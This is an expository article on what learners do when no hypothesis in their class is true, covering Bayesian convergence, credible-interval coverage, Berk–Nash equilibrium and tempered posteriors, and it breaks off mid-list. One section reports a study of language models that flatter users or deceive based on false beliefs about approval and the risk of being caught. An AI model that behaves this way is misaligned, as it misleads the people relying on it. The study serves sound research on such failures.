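# What a learner should do when the truth lies outside its hypothesis class

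## What does it mean for the truth to lie outside the hypothesis class?

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is a procedure that uses observations to improve its predictions or decisions, such as a regression that someone refits once a year or a program that plays poker. Most learners start from a fixed set of candidate descriptions of the world, called the hypothesis class, and use data to decide how far to rely on each candidate. When none of the candidates is true, statisticians call the class misspecified, and learning theorists call the problem non-realizable or unrealizable. This matters because many of the theorems that guarantee good predictions or decisions in the long run assume that the truth is in the class.

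### Hypotheses, beliefs and fit

Take a coin with an unknown bias. A hypothesis h assigns a probability to every possible run of observations, for example "heads comes up with probability 0.75, independently on each toss". The prior P(h) is the weight that the learner gives to h before it sees any data, and the likelihood P(data | h) is the probability of the observed data if h is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the weight of h after the data:

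P(h | data) = P(h) × P(data | h) / Σ P(h′) × P(data | h′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in the class. Suppose the class contains only the biases 0.25 and 0.75, each with prior one half. After one head, the posterior of 0.75 is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.125) = 0.75. After a second head, it is 0.9. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so the posterior depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

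A class is correctly specified, or realizable, if one of its members generated the data. In symbols, Q_θ = Q for some θ, where Q is the true distribution and Q_θ is the member with parameter θ. The two-member class is correctly specified if the coin's true bias is 0.75, but not if the coin is fair. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the statistical literature, adds that the definition leaves open whether the model or the data are at fault: an outlier may be a bad measurement or a sign that the model lacks a component. Game theorists use a related condition, the grain of truth, which requires the true process to have positive prior probability, however small. The two conditions are equivalent for a finite class in which every member has positive prior probability.

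A class with no true member still has better and worse ones. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average log-likelihood ratio between the truth and a hypothesis:

KL(Q‖Q_θ) = E_Q[log(q(Y) / q_θ(Y))]

Here q and q_θ are the probabilities (or densities) that the two distributions give to an observation Y, and the average is over data from the truth. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions agree, and it is infinite if the hypothesis gives probability zero to something that does happen. For a coin with true bias p it becomes p log(p/θ) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − θ)). Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, take a fair coin and the class {0.25, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9}. With natural logarithms the four divergences are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so 0.6 fits best. With the class {0.25, 0.75} the two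 members tie at 0.144. The order of the arguments matters, so the divergence is not a distance. It is 0.511 when the true bias is 0.5 and the hypothesis is 0.9, but 0.368 when the two are swapped.

### Why the truth is usually missing

Jewson writes that the assumptions behind Bayes' rule almost never hold in practice, because nobody has time to state the infinitely many probability judgements that a prior contains, and because a correct likelihood for observational or high-dimensional data is hard to write down. In models with finitely many parameters, the influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not fix a wrong likelihood. Esponda and Pouzo add that people may adopt a false model on purpose, because the true environment is too complex to represent, or may hold one because of a bias they do not notice, such as overconfidence.

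Enlarging the hypothesis class is good advice for coins, but it helps much less when the learner is part of the world it has to describe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what goes wrong when theories of rational choice place the agent outside its environment. It points out that a fully detailed model of the world would include a fully detailed model of the learner. That self-model would already be as big as the learner, leaving no room to model the rest of the world.

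In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea. Their environment is an unbounded computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. The agent is an automaton that runs inside a finite patch of the grid. They prove that the size of the automaton's internal state limits its capacity, so every such agent, however large, has patterns of input and output it cannot produce.

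A learner smaller than the world could still hold a true description of it, because a short rule can generate a very large world. The rules of the Game of Life, for example, fit into a sentence. Demski and Garrabrant grant that such a learner might know the true physics and the initial conditions, and merely be unable to work out what follows from them. But then it cannot tell what probability the true hypothesis gives to the next observation, and it needs that number to apply Bayes' rule. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, makes a related point. A learner that has to run on real hardware usually needs hypotheses that take little computation to simulate, and once its class contains only those, nobody can assume that the true environment is among them. This argument is stronger than the one from size, because it applies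 even when the world has a short description.

Other agents make the difficulty worse, even for a learner with unlimited computing power. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, does Bayesian learning over the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself is not computable in this sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI therefore falls outside the first one's class, so guarantees that assume a true hypothesis no longer apply. Adding AIXI to the class produces a new learner, which raises the question of whether the expanded class contains that learner.

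Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the general pattern with two players in a known game, each of whom assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that does well against every member of H may not itself belong to H. If both players adopt such strategies, at least one of them faces an opponent outside the class. Finding a broad and natural class that contains its own good learners is called the grain of truth problem, and impossibility theorems for mutual prediction in game theory show how hard it is. The most general positive results rely on reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that all the agents must then share one oracle, which amounts to central coordination of their designs, something rivals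 seldom arrange.

### Where the data come from

The harm from a hypothesis class that excludes the truth depends on what produces the data. The least harmful source is a fixed process, which the learner's predictions do not affect. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives the example of weather prediction, where the forecast does not change the rain. A fixed process can be more complex than a series of coin flips. In online learning, where data arrive one round at a time, theorists allow any sequence of outcomes that is settled before the first round, and call its source oblivious.

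But the learner's own actions often shape what it sees. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls the class correctly specified in this setting only if a single hypothesis matches the true distribution of outcomes for every action the learner could take. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a seller can charge 2 or 10 and sells on average 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller believes that average sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The pair α = 40, β = 3 predicts exactly 34 units at the low price, and the pair α = 33, β = 3.1 predicts exactly 2 at the high price. Only α = 42, β = 4 gets both right, and the seller has ruled it out. A seller who always charged the same price could find a hypothesis that matched average sales perfectly and never learn that the class excluded the truth.

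Predictions can also change what they are meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys cases in which using a predictive model shifts the distribution it was meant to predict, so that retraining on the new data causes another shift. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers to another road. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that predictions can be self-negating, with outcomes moving away from whatever the forecaster publishes. This can happen without anyone intending it.

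Such a responsive process is tractable because its rule of response doesn't change. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies opponents whose behaviour depends, through a fixed rule, on the learner's last m policies. A learner that keeps one policy for m episodes then sees the opponent's settled response to it, so experimenting is useful.

A strategic agent offers no such assurance. It chooses its behaviour by anticipating how the learner will respond, and it may know the learner's method in full. Much of the theory of misspecified learning in games leaves this case out. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge that a player who knew the others' learning rules could try to manipulate those players, and that play need not then settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Modelling this manipulation leads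 to a regress of beliefs about beliefs, which their equilibrium concept avoids by assuming that each player responds to the play it observes.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows how an adversary can exploit knowledge of a learner's method. EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among several options, computes a probability for each option from past observations by a deterministic formula. An adversary can therefore repeat the calculation and set the loss on each option equal to its current probability. EXP3 then drifts towards choosing uniformly, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the player had stuck to any one option, its average loss per round would have shrunk towards zero.

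### A guessing game and three ways to keep score

We can combine these pieces in a small game where, each round, the learner guesses heads or tails while the opponent picks a side. The learner scores +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The opponent may know the learner's program and the whole history of play, but it cannot see the result of a private coin toss the learner makes in the current round.

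If the learner guesses heads with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − 1 when the opponent picks heads and 1 − 2p when the opponent picks tails. The worse of the two is −|2p − 1|, and the learner does best in this respect at p = 1/2, where it equals 0. That number is the game's maximin value, the highest expected payoff that a player can secure whatever the others do:

maximin value = max over the learner's strategies of (min over the opponent's strategies of expected payoff)

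A payoff guarantee is a proved lower bound on what the learner earns, under stated conditions. Many such bounds require the class to contain a true hypothesis. A safety guarantee is a payoff guarantee that holds even if every hypothesis in the class is false. For example, a learner that guesses by tossing a fair coin is guaranteed an average of 0 per round against any opponent who cannot see the toss. But it also averages 0 against an opponent who picks heads every time, while a learner that noticed the pattern would earn +1 per round.

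Suppose the learner believes that the opponent tosses a coin whose probability of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75, each with prior probability 0.5. It guesses the more probable side, or heads in a tie. If the belief is right, the learner soon identifies the bias and earns 0.5 per round on average. But it actually faces a countering opponent, who computes the learner's guess and picks the other side. In round one the learner guesses heads and the opponent picks tails. The learner's probability for the 0.75 coin falls to 0.25 and its predicted chance of heads falls to 0.375, so it switches to tails. The opponent then picks heads, the probability for the 0.75 coin returns to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. After 100 rounds the learner has lost 100, although it expected to gain 0.25 before each even-numbered round.

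The predicament resembles an example from Demski and Garrabrant, in which someone has to map the final route of a road while the builders look at the map and build so as to disprove it. Any fixed map will be wrong. The opponent doesn't need to be cleverer than the learner. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that makes each of its predictions false, and that the shortest program for the sequence is at most a constant longer than the shortest program for the predictor. A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and flipping each answer, which adds little computing time. A predictor that randomises can get some guesses right, but a version of the same method holds it to about half. In the guessing game, that gives a payoff of about 0, which is again the maximin value.

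The remaining way to score the learner is by its regret, which is how much more a stated benchmark would have earned than the learner did. The standard benchmark is the best single action against the moves the opponent actually made. Over the 100 rounds those moves alternated between tails and heads, so "always heads" would have broken even against them, and the learner's regret is 100. But if the learner had guessed heads every time, the countering opponent would have picked tails every time. Arora and colleagues argue that standard regret loses much of its meaning against an opponent who reacts, because it compares the learner with a player whose moves change while the opponent keeps answering the old ones. They propose policy regret, which scores the benchmark against the moves the opponent would have made in response to it. Compared with "always heads", the learner's policy regret is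 0, since that policy would also have lost 100. Compared with fair-coin guessing, it is 100. A learner can therefore have low regret and still lose heavily, so a bound on regret means little until one knows the benchmark.

Learning theorists usually handle misspecification with agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and bound the learner's regret against a given class of strategies. Kosoy and Pathak report that such guarantees are hard to obtain outside supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). In reinforcement learning, where actions affect later observations and rewards, they report that the guarantees usually require too much data to be practical.

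Researchers in several fields have developed other responses. Statisticians temper the posterior, raising the likelihood to a power below 1 so that data count for less, or they check the model for signs that every hypothesis is false. In robust control, the learner plans for the worst case among distributions near the model. Game-playing programs limit how much they risk by relying on a model of the opponent. Other researchers use sets of probability distributions, called credal sets, so that a hypothesis need only describe part of the world. Designers can also have the learner switch to a conservative fallback policy when its model is in doubt, which has an obvious use in overseeing AI systems. Each response has its own guarantees, and the test for each guarantee is whether it holds when the data come from the countering opponent, an agent who knows the learner's method and wants it to fail.

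## What does a Bayesian learner do when every hypothesis is false?

Bayes' rule works the same way whether or not the class contains the truth. The posterior weights always sum to one, so a learner can become almost certain of a hypothesis that fits badly, as long as the others fit worse.

### Learning from a fixed process

Suppose that each observation is an independent draw from the same true distribution Q, and that nothing the learner does affects Q. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the posterior then concentrates on the best-fitting hypotheses, those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. To see why, let h* be a best-fitting hypothesis and h a worse one. After t observations Y₁, …, Yₜ, the odds between them are

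P(h | data) / P(h* | data) = [P(h) / P(h*)] × exp(Σ log[q_h(Yᵢ) / q_h*(Yᵢ)])

Each term in the sum is −ρ on average, where ρ = KL(Q‖h) − KL(Q‖h*) is the amount by which h fits worse than h*. By the law of large numbers, the sum stays close to −ρt, so the odds in favour of h shrink roughly like e^(−ρt). The prior only sets the starting odds, so h* eventually overtakes h as long as its prior is positive.

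For a finite class this is nearly the whole proof. With a continuum of hypotheses, the averages have to converge for all of them together, and the prior has to put some weight near the best fit. Esponda and Pouzo ensure this by assuming a closed and bounded set of parameters, a prior density that stays above some positive number, and limits on how extreme the likelihood ratios can get. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe, under conditions on the size of the class and on the prior weight near the best fit.

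If the learner faces the fair coin again with the class {0.25, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9} and equal priors, then after 50 heads and 50 tails the odds of 0.6 against its nearest rival, 0.3, are (0.24/0.21)^50, or about 790 to 1. The learner becomes almost certain that heads has probability 0.6, although half of the tosses come up tails. How much this error harms the learner depends on the decision. It does no harm in the guessing game, because every guess earns 0 on average against a fair coin. But a learner that buys tickets paying a dollar on heads will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth 50, and further tosses will make it more confident in that price.

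If the coin is fair and the class is {0.25, 0.75}, the two hypotheses are equally wrong and the posterior never settles. Each toss moves the log-odds of 0.75 against 0.25 by log 3, up for heads and down for tails, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. Such a walk swings between arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values forever, so the posterior probability of 0.75 repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1 and then to 0. The learner is still confident in one of the two biases most of the time. After 10,000 tosses, starting from equal priors, there is about a 96% chance that it is more than 99% sure of one of them.

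The learner could not have foreseen this, because a theorem of the probabilist Joseph Doob implies that a Bayesian gives probability one to its own beliefs eventually converging. But that probability comes from the learner's own prior and likelihoods. When the truth is outside the class, the data follow some other distribution, and the theorem no longer guarantees convergence.

### Why credible intervals lose their coverage

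Statisticians usually report a credible interval rather than a single best hypothesis. This is a range of parameter values to which the posterior assigns, say, 95% probability. If the model is true and the sample is large, the interval also has the right coverage, meaning that about 95% of the intervals from many repetitions of the study would contain the true parameter. This happens because, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution with the same spread as the sampling error of the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. This result is called the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

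When the model is false, the posterior and the estimate still home in on the same place, the best-fitting parameter, but their spreads come apart. For n observations the two covariance matrices are approximately

posterior: V⁻¹ / n  estimate: V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

V is the expected Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the negative log-likelihood at the best fit, and measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameter moves away. J is the covariance of the gradient there, and measures how much the gradient varies from one observation to the next. Statisticians call V⁻¹JV⁻¹ the sandwich covariance. If the model is true, V equals J, so the sandwich reduces to V⁻¹ and the two spreads agree.

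For example, suppose an analyst estimates a mean and assumes normal data with variance 1, but the true variance is 4. Then V = 1 and J = 4. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample mean, but the sample mean's actual standard error is 2/√n, so the interval covers the true mean only about 67% of the time. Coverage stays at 67% as n grows because the interval's width and the standard error shrink in proportion. If the true variance were 1/4, the same interval would be needlessly wide and cover the mean more than 99.9% of the time. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) confirms that credible intervals can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution. *Variational bagging* (2025) is motivated by the same mismatch and aims to produce more reliable intervals.

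The learner in this example still estimates the mean correctly and is wrong only about its uncertainty. It doesn't follow that Bayes always finds the best available hypothesis when the model is misspecified.

### A case in which Bayes misses the best classifier

Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a problem in which Berk's conclusion fails. The task is to predict a label, 0 or 1, from a list of features. The learner has an infinite list of classifiers c₀, c₁, c₂, …, each of which uses the value of its own feature as its guess. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner turns the classifiers into probability distributions in a common way, by assuming that the best classifier errs with some fixed probability θ, whatever the input. Among the resulting hypotheses, the one with the smallest KL divergence pairs the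 most accurate classifier with its true error rate. If Berk's conclusion held here, the posterior would concentrate on that classifier.

In one version of the construction, c₀ is wrong on 20% of examples and every other classifier is wrong on 35%. The other classifiers are all correct on the easy 30% of examples. On the remaining 70%, each is in effect correct with probability 1/2, independently of the others.

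After m examples, about 0.7m have been hard, so any given bad classifier has a chance of about 2^(−0.7m) of having made no mistakes. But the list is infinite, and at least one of the first 2^(0.7m) or so entries will almost certainly have a perfect record. The prior falls off slowly, roughly like 1/k for the k-th entry, so this lucky classifier has a prior weight of about 2^(−0.7m), and it fits every label. The good classifier has a decent prior, but its 20% error rate reduces its likelihood to about 2^(−0.722m), where 0.722 is the entropy in bits of a coin with bias 0.2. For large m, the lucky classifier therefore has more posterior weight. It will err on 35% of new examples and soon lose its perfect record, but by then another classifier further down the list will have replaced it.

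Grünwald and Langford proved that, with probability approaching one, the classifier with the highest posterior probability is a bad one. After a slight change to the hard examples, the full Bayesian prediction, which averages over all classifiers, does about as badly. The gap in their construction is largest when the best classifier errs 20% of the time and Bayes errs 36% of the time. The result holds for any prior probability of c₀ below one, even 0.99. They also proved that if the best error rate is μ, the long-run share of mistakes cannot exceed the entropy of μ in bits. This limit is informative only when μ is below about 0.11, because for larger values it exceeds one half, the error rate of coin-tossing.

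The data do contain enough information to find c₀. A simple rule succeeds with the same prior and the same examples, by choosing the classifier that minimises

observed error rate + √[(ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m]

The second term penalizes low prior probability. When m is large, this penalty is about 0.49 for the lucky classifier and vanishes for c₀, leaving c₀ with a score of 0.2. The rule works because it scores classifiers directly by their errors, whereas Bayes' rule scores them by their likelihood. The two criteria agree in the long run only under conditions that this problem violates.

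Theorems that guarantee Bayesian convergence to the best fit usually assume that the class is either simple or convex. In a simple class, such as one that is finite or described by finitely many parameters, observed fit is close to true fit for all hypotheses at once. In a convex class, any weighted average of hypotheses is itself a hypothesis. The class here is not simple, because however many examples arrive, some classifier can fit them by luck (the class has infinite VC dimension). It is also not convex, because a mixture of two classifiers need not be another classifier with a constant error rate. Adding all the mixtures would restore convergence to the smallest KL divergence, but Grünwald and Langford point out that the best-fitting mixture can classify worse than c₀.

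It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The gap shrinks if the prior falls off faster, and Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians have mostly used the conversion for classifiers with real-valued outputs. With decision trees, for instance, Bayesians more often let the error rate vary between branches, which avoids the misspecification but requires a much larger class. Still, the example disproves the general claim that Bayes with a false model finds the best available hypothesis. Grünwald later developed SafeBayes, a tempered form of Bayesian updating, for misspecified models.

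### When actions shape the data

When a learner's actions affect what it observes, the best-fitting hypothesis depends on those actions, which in turn depend on which hypothesis the learner believes. Economists study the equilibria of this feedback loop.

An older concept, self-confirming equilibrium, requires each player to act optimally on beliefs that the player's own observations do not contradict. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describes such beliefs as indistinguishable from the truth given the feedback that equilibrium play generates. They can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. If the class excludes the truth, however, there may be no hypothesis that passes even this test. Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) therefore asks only for the best available fit. For a single learner, a distribution σ over actions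 is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ such that

1. every action that σ uses is optimal under μ, and
2. μ gives weight only to hypotheses that minimise the KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions in σ.

If the learner's actions converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They need not converge, as the earlier example of the seller who can charge 2 or 10 shows. If the seller keeps charging 2, the best fit (α = 40, β = 3) predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, for revenue of 100 against 68 at the low price, so the seller switches. Actual revenue at the high price is only 20, and every demand curve that fits this result predicts more revenue at the low price, so the seller switches back. This cycle continues forever, though the share of the time spent at each price converges. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, the seller charges 10 one time in 36 and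 believes that α = 40 and β = 10/3. It therefore expects to earn about 67 at either price, although it actually earns 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one.

In other cases behaviour does converge, and the evidence seems to support the false model. Esponda and Pouzo discuss an example from Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, which we illustrate with our own numbers. A worker's average output is (ability + effort) × return. Ability and return are both 1, but the worker is certain of having ability 2 and learns only about the return. Effort a costs a²/2, so the best effort equals the believed return. If the worker starts with the correct belief that the return is 1, they put in effort 1, expect output of 3, and get 2. Because they are certain of their ability, they conclude that the return is lower than they thought, and 2/3 fits the result. They cut effort to 2/3, output falls again, and their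 estimate drops to 0.625. Effort and believed return both eventually settle at about 0.618.

At that point the worker predicts an average output of 1.618 and gets it, so more data at this level of effort would never reveal a mistake. The worker's net payoff is 1.43, whereas someone who ignored all the data and kept the initial belief would have earned 1.5. Learning made the worker's decisions worse and never changed the false belief about ability.

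When a learner controls its own data, a small error in its hypothesis class can also lead to large errors in its beliefs. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, due to Frick, Iijima and Ishii, someone learns about their own ability from successes and failures. The chance of success is effort × ability plus a base rate, which the person slightly underestimates. Effort is worthwhile only as a way to learn, so it falls towards zero as the person becomes more certain. Almost all successes then come from the base rate, but there are slightly more of them than the person expects, and they attribute the excess to ability. Their belief converges to the highest ability in the class, whatever their true ability and however small the underestimate.

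There can also be several equilibria. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) examines Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one hypothesis from its posterior each round and acts as if it were true. In one case, two false hypotheses imply different best actions, and each fits best when the learner takes the action it implies. The learner then ends up with one or the other by chance, and the paper derives the probability of each outcome.

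Esponda and Pouzo use a looser concept, Berk–Nash rationalizability, for behaviour that never settles. It starts with all the actions and repeatedly deletes those that are not optimal under any best-fitting belief, where the fit may be to data from any mix of the remaining actions. The process ends when no more actions can be deleted. With probability one, every action that the learner takes infinitely often survives. Both of the seller's prices survive, for example. The surviving set is an outer bound on long-run behaviour, since it may include actions that do not persist. These results assume that the learner never suspects that its hypothesis class is misspecified. The economist Giacomo Lanzani drops this assumption in work on learners who are concerned about misspecification.

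### Do language models hold self-sustaining false beliefs?

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to AI in *Epistemic Traps*. They argue that language models flatter, make things up and deceive because they act rationally on false models of the world, and that this behaviour can persist even when training rewards the alternative.

Their model of sycophancy has an agent that can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it. The user approves of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The agent's hypotheses have a single parameter θ: agreement wins approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ. A user who usually approves of both, or of neither, is outside this class. If the agent agrees a share π of the time, the best-fitting value is

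θ* = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

and the agent prefers to agree when θ* exceeds 0.5. Let p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.9. An agent that always agrees learns that θ = 0.6 and infers that correction would please the user only 40% of the time. It therefore never finds out that the real figure is 90%. With p_S = 0.2 and p_H = 0.4, each action disappoints the agent and makes the other look good, so it alternates. Honesty is the only rationalizable action when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. An agent with a correct class would need only p_H > p_S. Xu and colleagues treat hallucination as the same model with different labels, in which the agent confuses fluency with accuracy.

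The researchers tested the predictions on six language models from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Each model saw questions from a user with a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and chose whether to agree with the user or correct them. The researchers instructed the models to maximise a satisfaction score of 0 or 1 and to look at the history of the last 10 rounds to see which responses earned it. The models' weights did not change. The researchers tried a 10 × 10 grid of values for p_S and p_H, with 10 runs of 50 rounds at each point, and measured behaviour over the last fifth of each run.

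| Approval rates | Prediction, one-parameter class | Prediction, correct class | Result in the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement below 0.5, correction above | Always corrects | Always corrects | Median rate of agreement near zero |
| Agreement above 0.5, correction below | Always agrees | Always agrees | Agreement nearly all the time |
| Both above 0.5 | Can settle on either | Settles on the action with more approval | Wide spread between runs |
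| Both below 0.5 | Alternates | Settles on the action with more approval | Most frequent switching |

The results match the theory of Xu and colleagues well, but a simpler explanation also fits. Suppose an agent with a correct class tracks a separate approval rate for each action, initially puts both at one half, remembers 10 rounds and never experiments. It would stay with an action that pleased the user more than half of the time, without trying the other, and would abandon one that pleased the user less than half of the time. This would produce broadly the same four patterns, with the same boundaries at 0.5. The experiment can't distinguish this agent from one that believes the approval rates for agreement and correction must sum to one. Xu and colleagues assume that training has given the models this belief, but they did not measure it. A better test would be to ask a model that has only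 ever agreed how likely the user is to approve of a correction, and check whether its answer falls as approval of agreement rises.

Their model of deception concerns beliefs about risk. Honesty pays 10, successful deception pays 100, and getting caught costs 100. Deception is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45

The agent considers only risks within some interval. If the whole interval is below 0.45, the agent deceives forever, however often it gets caught, because its best fit is the top of the interval, which is still too low to deter it. If the whole interval is above 0.45, it never deceives. If the interval extends to both sides of 0.45 and the true risk is above 0.45, honesty is an equilibrium and deception is not. Deception is still rationalizable, because an honest agent collects no evidence about the risk and can hold any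 belief in the interval.

The second experiment gave the same six models this choice at 11 levels of true risk from 0 to 1, again with 10 runs of 50 rounds and a 10-round history. This time the prompts supplied the beliefs. The first prompt stated that the risk was under 10% and that the model rarely updated this estimate, even after failures. Models given this prompt deceived nearly 100% of the time, even when they were caught every time. The second prompt put the risk above 90%, and models given it almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. The third instructed the model to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. These models deceived less as the true risk rose, but often did not stop completely when it was above 0.45.

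The researchers wrote the beliefs into the prompts, so the first two results show that models will follow an instruction about risk even when their experience contradicts it. They are not evidence that ordinary training produces such beliefs. The third result can be explained without the theory. A Bayesian that remembered everything would learn more about the risk each time it deceived, and would stop for good after finitely many attempts. A model that sees only 10 rounds can draw a lucky sample, or lose its record of failures after a period of honesty, and then deceive again.

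Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should restrict what an agent can believe, so that none of its possible beliefs justifies an unsafe action. In their game this works for the pessimistic agent, and because that agent ignores evidence, nobody can persuade it by manipulating the evidence. But the protection depends on the payoffs. Raising the reward for successful deception from 100 to 2,000 would raise the threshold from 0.45 to about 0.95, and an agent that put the risk at 90% would then find deception worthwhile.

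### The guessing game

In the guessing game, the learner with the class {0.25, 0.75} would break even on average against a fair coin, while its log-odds would fluctuate without bound. Against the countering opponent, its log-odds alternate between 0 and −log 3, and it loses every round.

The learner's guesses split evenly between heads and tails. That split is a Berk–Nash equilibrium because the two biases fit the opponent's moves equally well, and a learner that gives them equal weight has no reason to prefer either guess. The learner expects to break even, and it would if it chose each guess by tossing a private coin. But the theorems about misspecified learning describe long-run frequencies, which do not determine the payoff against an opponent who can predict each guess.

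Adding the fair coin to the class does not help. Suppose the learner starts with equal priors on 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and again guesses heads in a tie. The play is the same as before, alternating tails and heads, and the fair coin now fits best. After 100 rounds the learner favours the fair coin over each alternative by about 1.8 million to one. It has also lost all 100 rounds, which would have probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if the coin were fair.

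## Does tempering the posterior help?

One response to a posterior that is too sure of a false hypothesis is to let the data count for less. Statisticians do this by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

P_η(h | data) = P(h) × P(data | h)^η / Σ P(h′) × P(data | h′)^η

The result is called a tempered posterior, or a power or fractional posterior. Setting η = 1 gives standard Bayes, while η = 0 leaves the learner with its prior whatever it observes.

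### What the learning rate changes

Tempering multiplies every log-likelihood by a learning rate η, so n observations weigh about as much as ηn would in standard Bayes. With the class {0.25, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9}, standard Bayes favoured 0.6 over 0.3 by about 790 to 1 after 50 heads and 50 tails. With η = 1/2, the odds are the square root of that, about 28 to 1. But they reach about 790 to 1 after 100 heads and 100 tails, so a fixed η delays false confidence but doesn't prevent it.

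The effect on credible intervals does not fade as the sample grows. With n observations, the tempered posterior has a covariance of about V⁻¹/(ηn), where V is again the curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the best fit. For the analyst who assumed a variance of 1 when the true variance was 4, setting η = 1/4 doubles the width of the 95% intervals and raises their coverage from 67% to 95%. If the true variance were 1/4, the right learning rate would be η = 4.

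The tempered posterior also has a justification that does not need a true hypothesis. It is the distribution q over hypotheses that minimises

E_q[−log P(data | h)] + (1/η) × KL(q‖prior)

The first term measures how badly the hypotheses fit the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. A smaller η makes that penalty heavier. Jewson points out that the standard posterior (η = 1) therefore remains meaningful under misspecification for anyone who accepts this criterion.

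### A regression that standard Bayes gets wrong

Much of the interest in learning rates below 1 comes from an experiment in Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). They wanted a more natural example of the failure that Grünwald and Langford had proved for classifiers.

In the simplest version, each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is normal noise with mean zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The average of y is therefore zero at every x. The learner fits polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. Only the assumption of constant variance is false. The class contains the correct curve, and the best-fitting hypothesis combines that curve with the average noise variance.

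After 100 points, standard Bayes had fitted a curve that was far from zero at most values of x. It did well when the researchers removed the points at (0, 0), even though those points lie exactly on the correct curve. A tempered posterior with η of about 0.4 did well with all the points included.

The main experiments replaced the powers of x with 50 or 100 separate input variables, only four of which affected y. With 50 variables and up to about 100 data points, the squared error of standard Bayes was about three times that of the best hypothesis. The posterior also favoured models with too many variables and predicted smaller errors than it made. Standard Bayes eventually recovered, but with 100 variables this took much more data. The tempered method needed about twice as many points as it did under a correct model, which is reasonable when half the points carry little information. When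 the model was correct, the tempered method did only slightly worse than standard Bayes.

Standard Bayes fails here because it predicts with an average of hypotheses, and that average can differ from every hypothesis in it. Every hypothesis in the class has constant noise, but the average can be very precise at x = 0 and less precise elsewhere. Grünwald and van Ommen measure this with the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that a forecast gave to what happened. The average predicts so well at x = 0 that its total log-loss is lower than that of the best single hypothesis, even though its curve is wrong everywhere else. They call this hypercompression. It should astonish a learner who trusts the model, because under the learner's own beliefs, the probability that the average beats a hypothesis drawn from the prior by K units of log-loss is at most e^(−K).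 In one run, the average was ahead of the best hypothesis by more than 30 units after about 90 data points.

The researchers concede that they chose the example to cause trouble and that it is unclear how often real data behave this way. The effect is weaker but still present when the easy points are scattered slightly around the origin.

### How SafeBayes chooses the learning rate

The right η depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate it. Grünwald's algorithm, SafeBayes, does this by testing how well each learning rate would have predicted the data in sequence:

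1. List some candidate values of η. The main experiments used 25 of them, from 1 down to 2⁻⁸.
2. For each candidate, compute the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 data points.
3. Find the log-loss that each hypothesis suffers on point i, and average these losses using the posterior weights.
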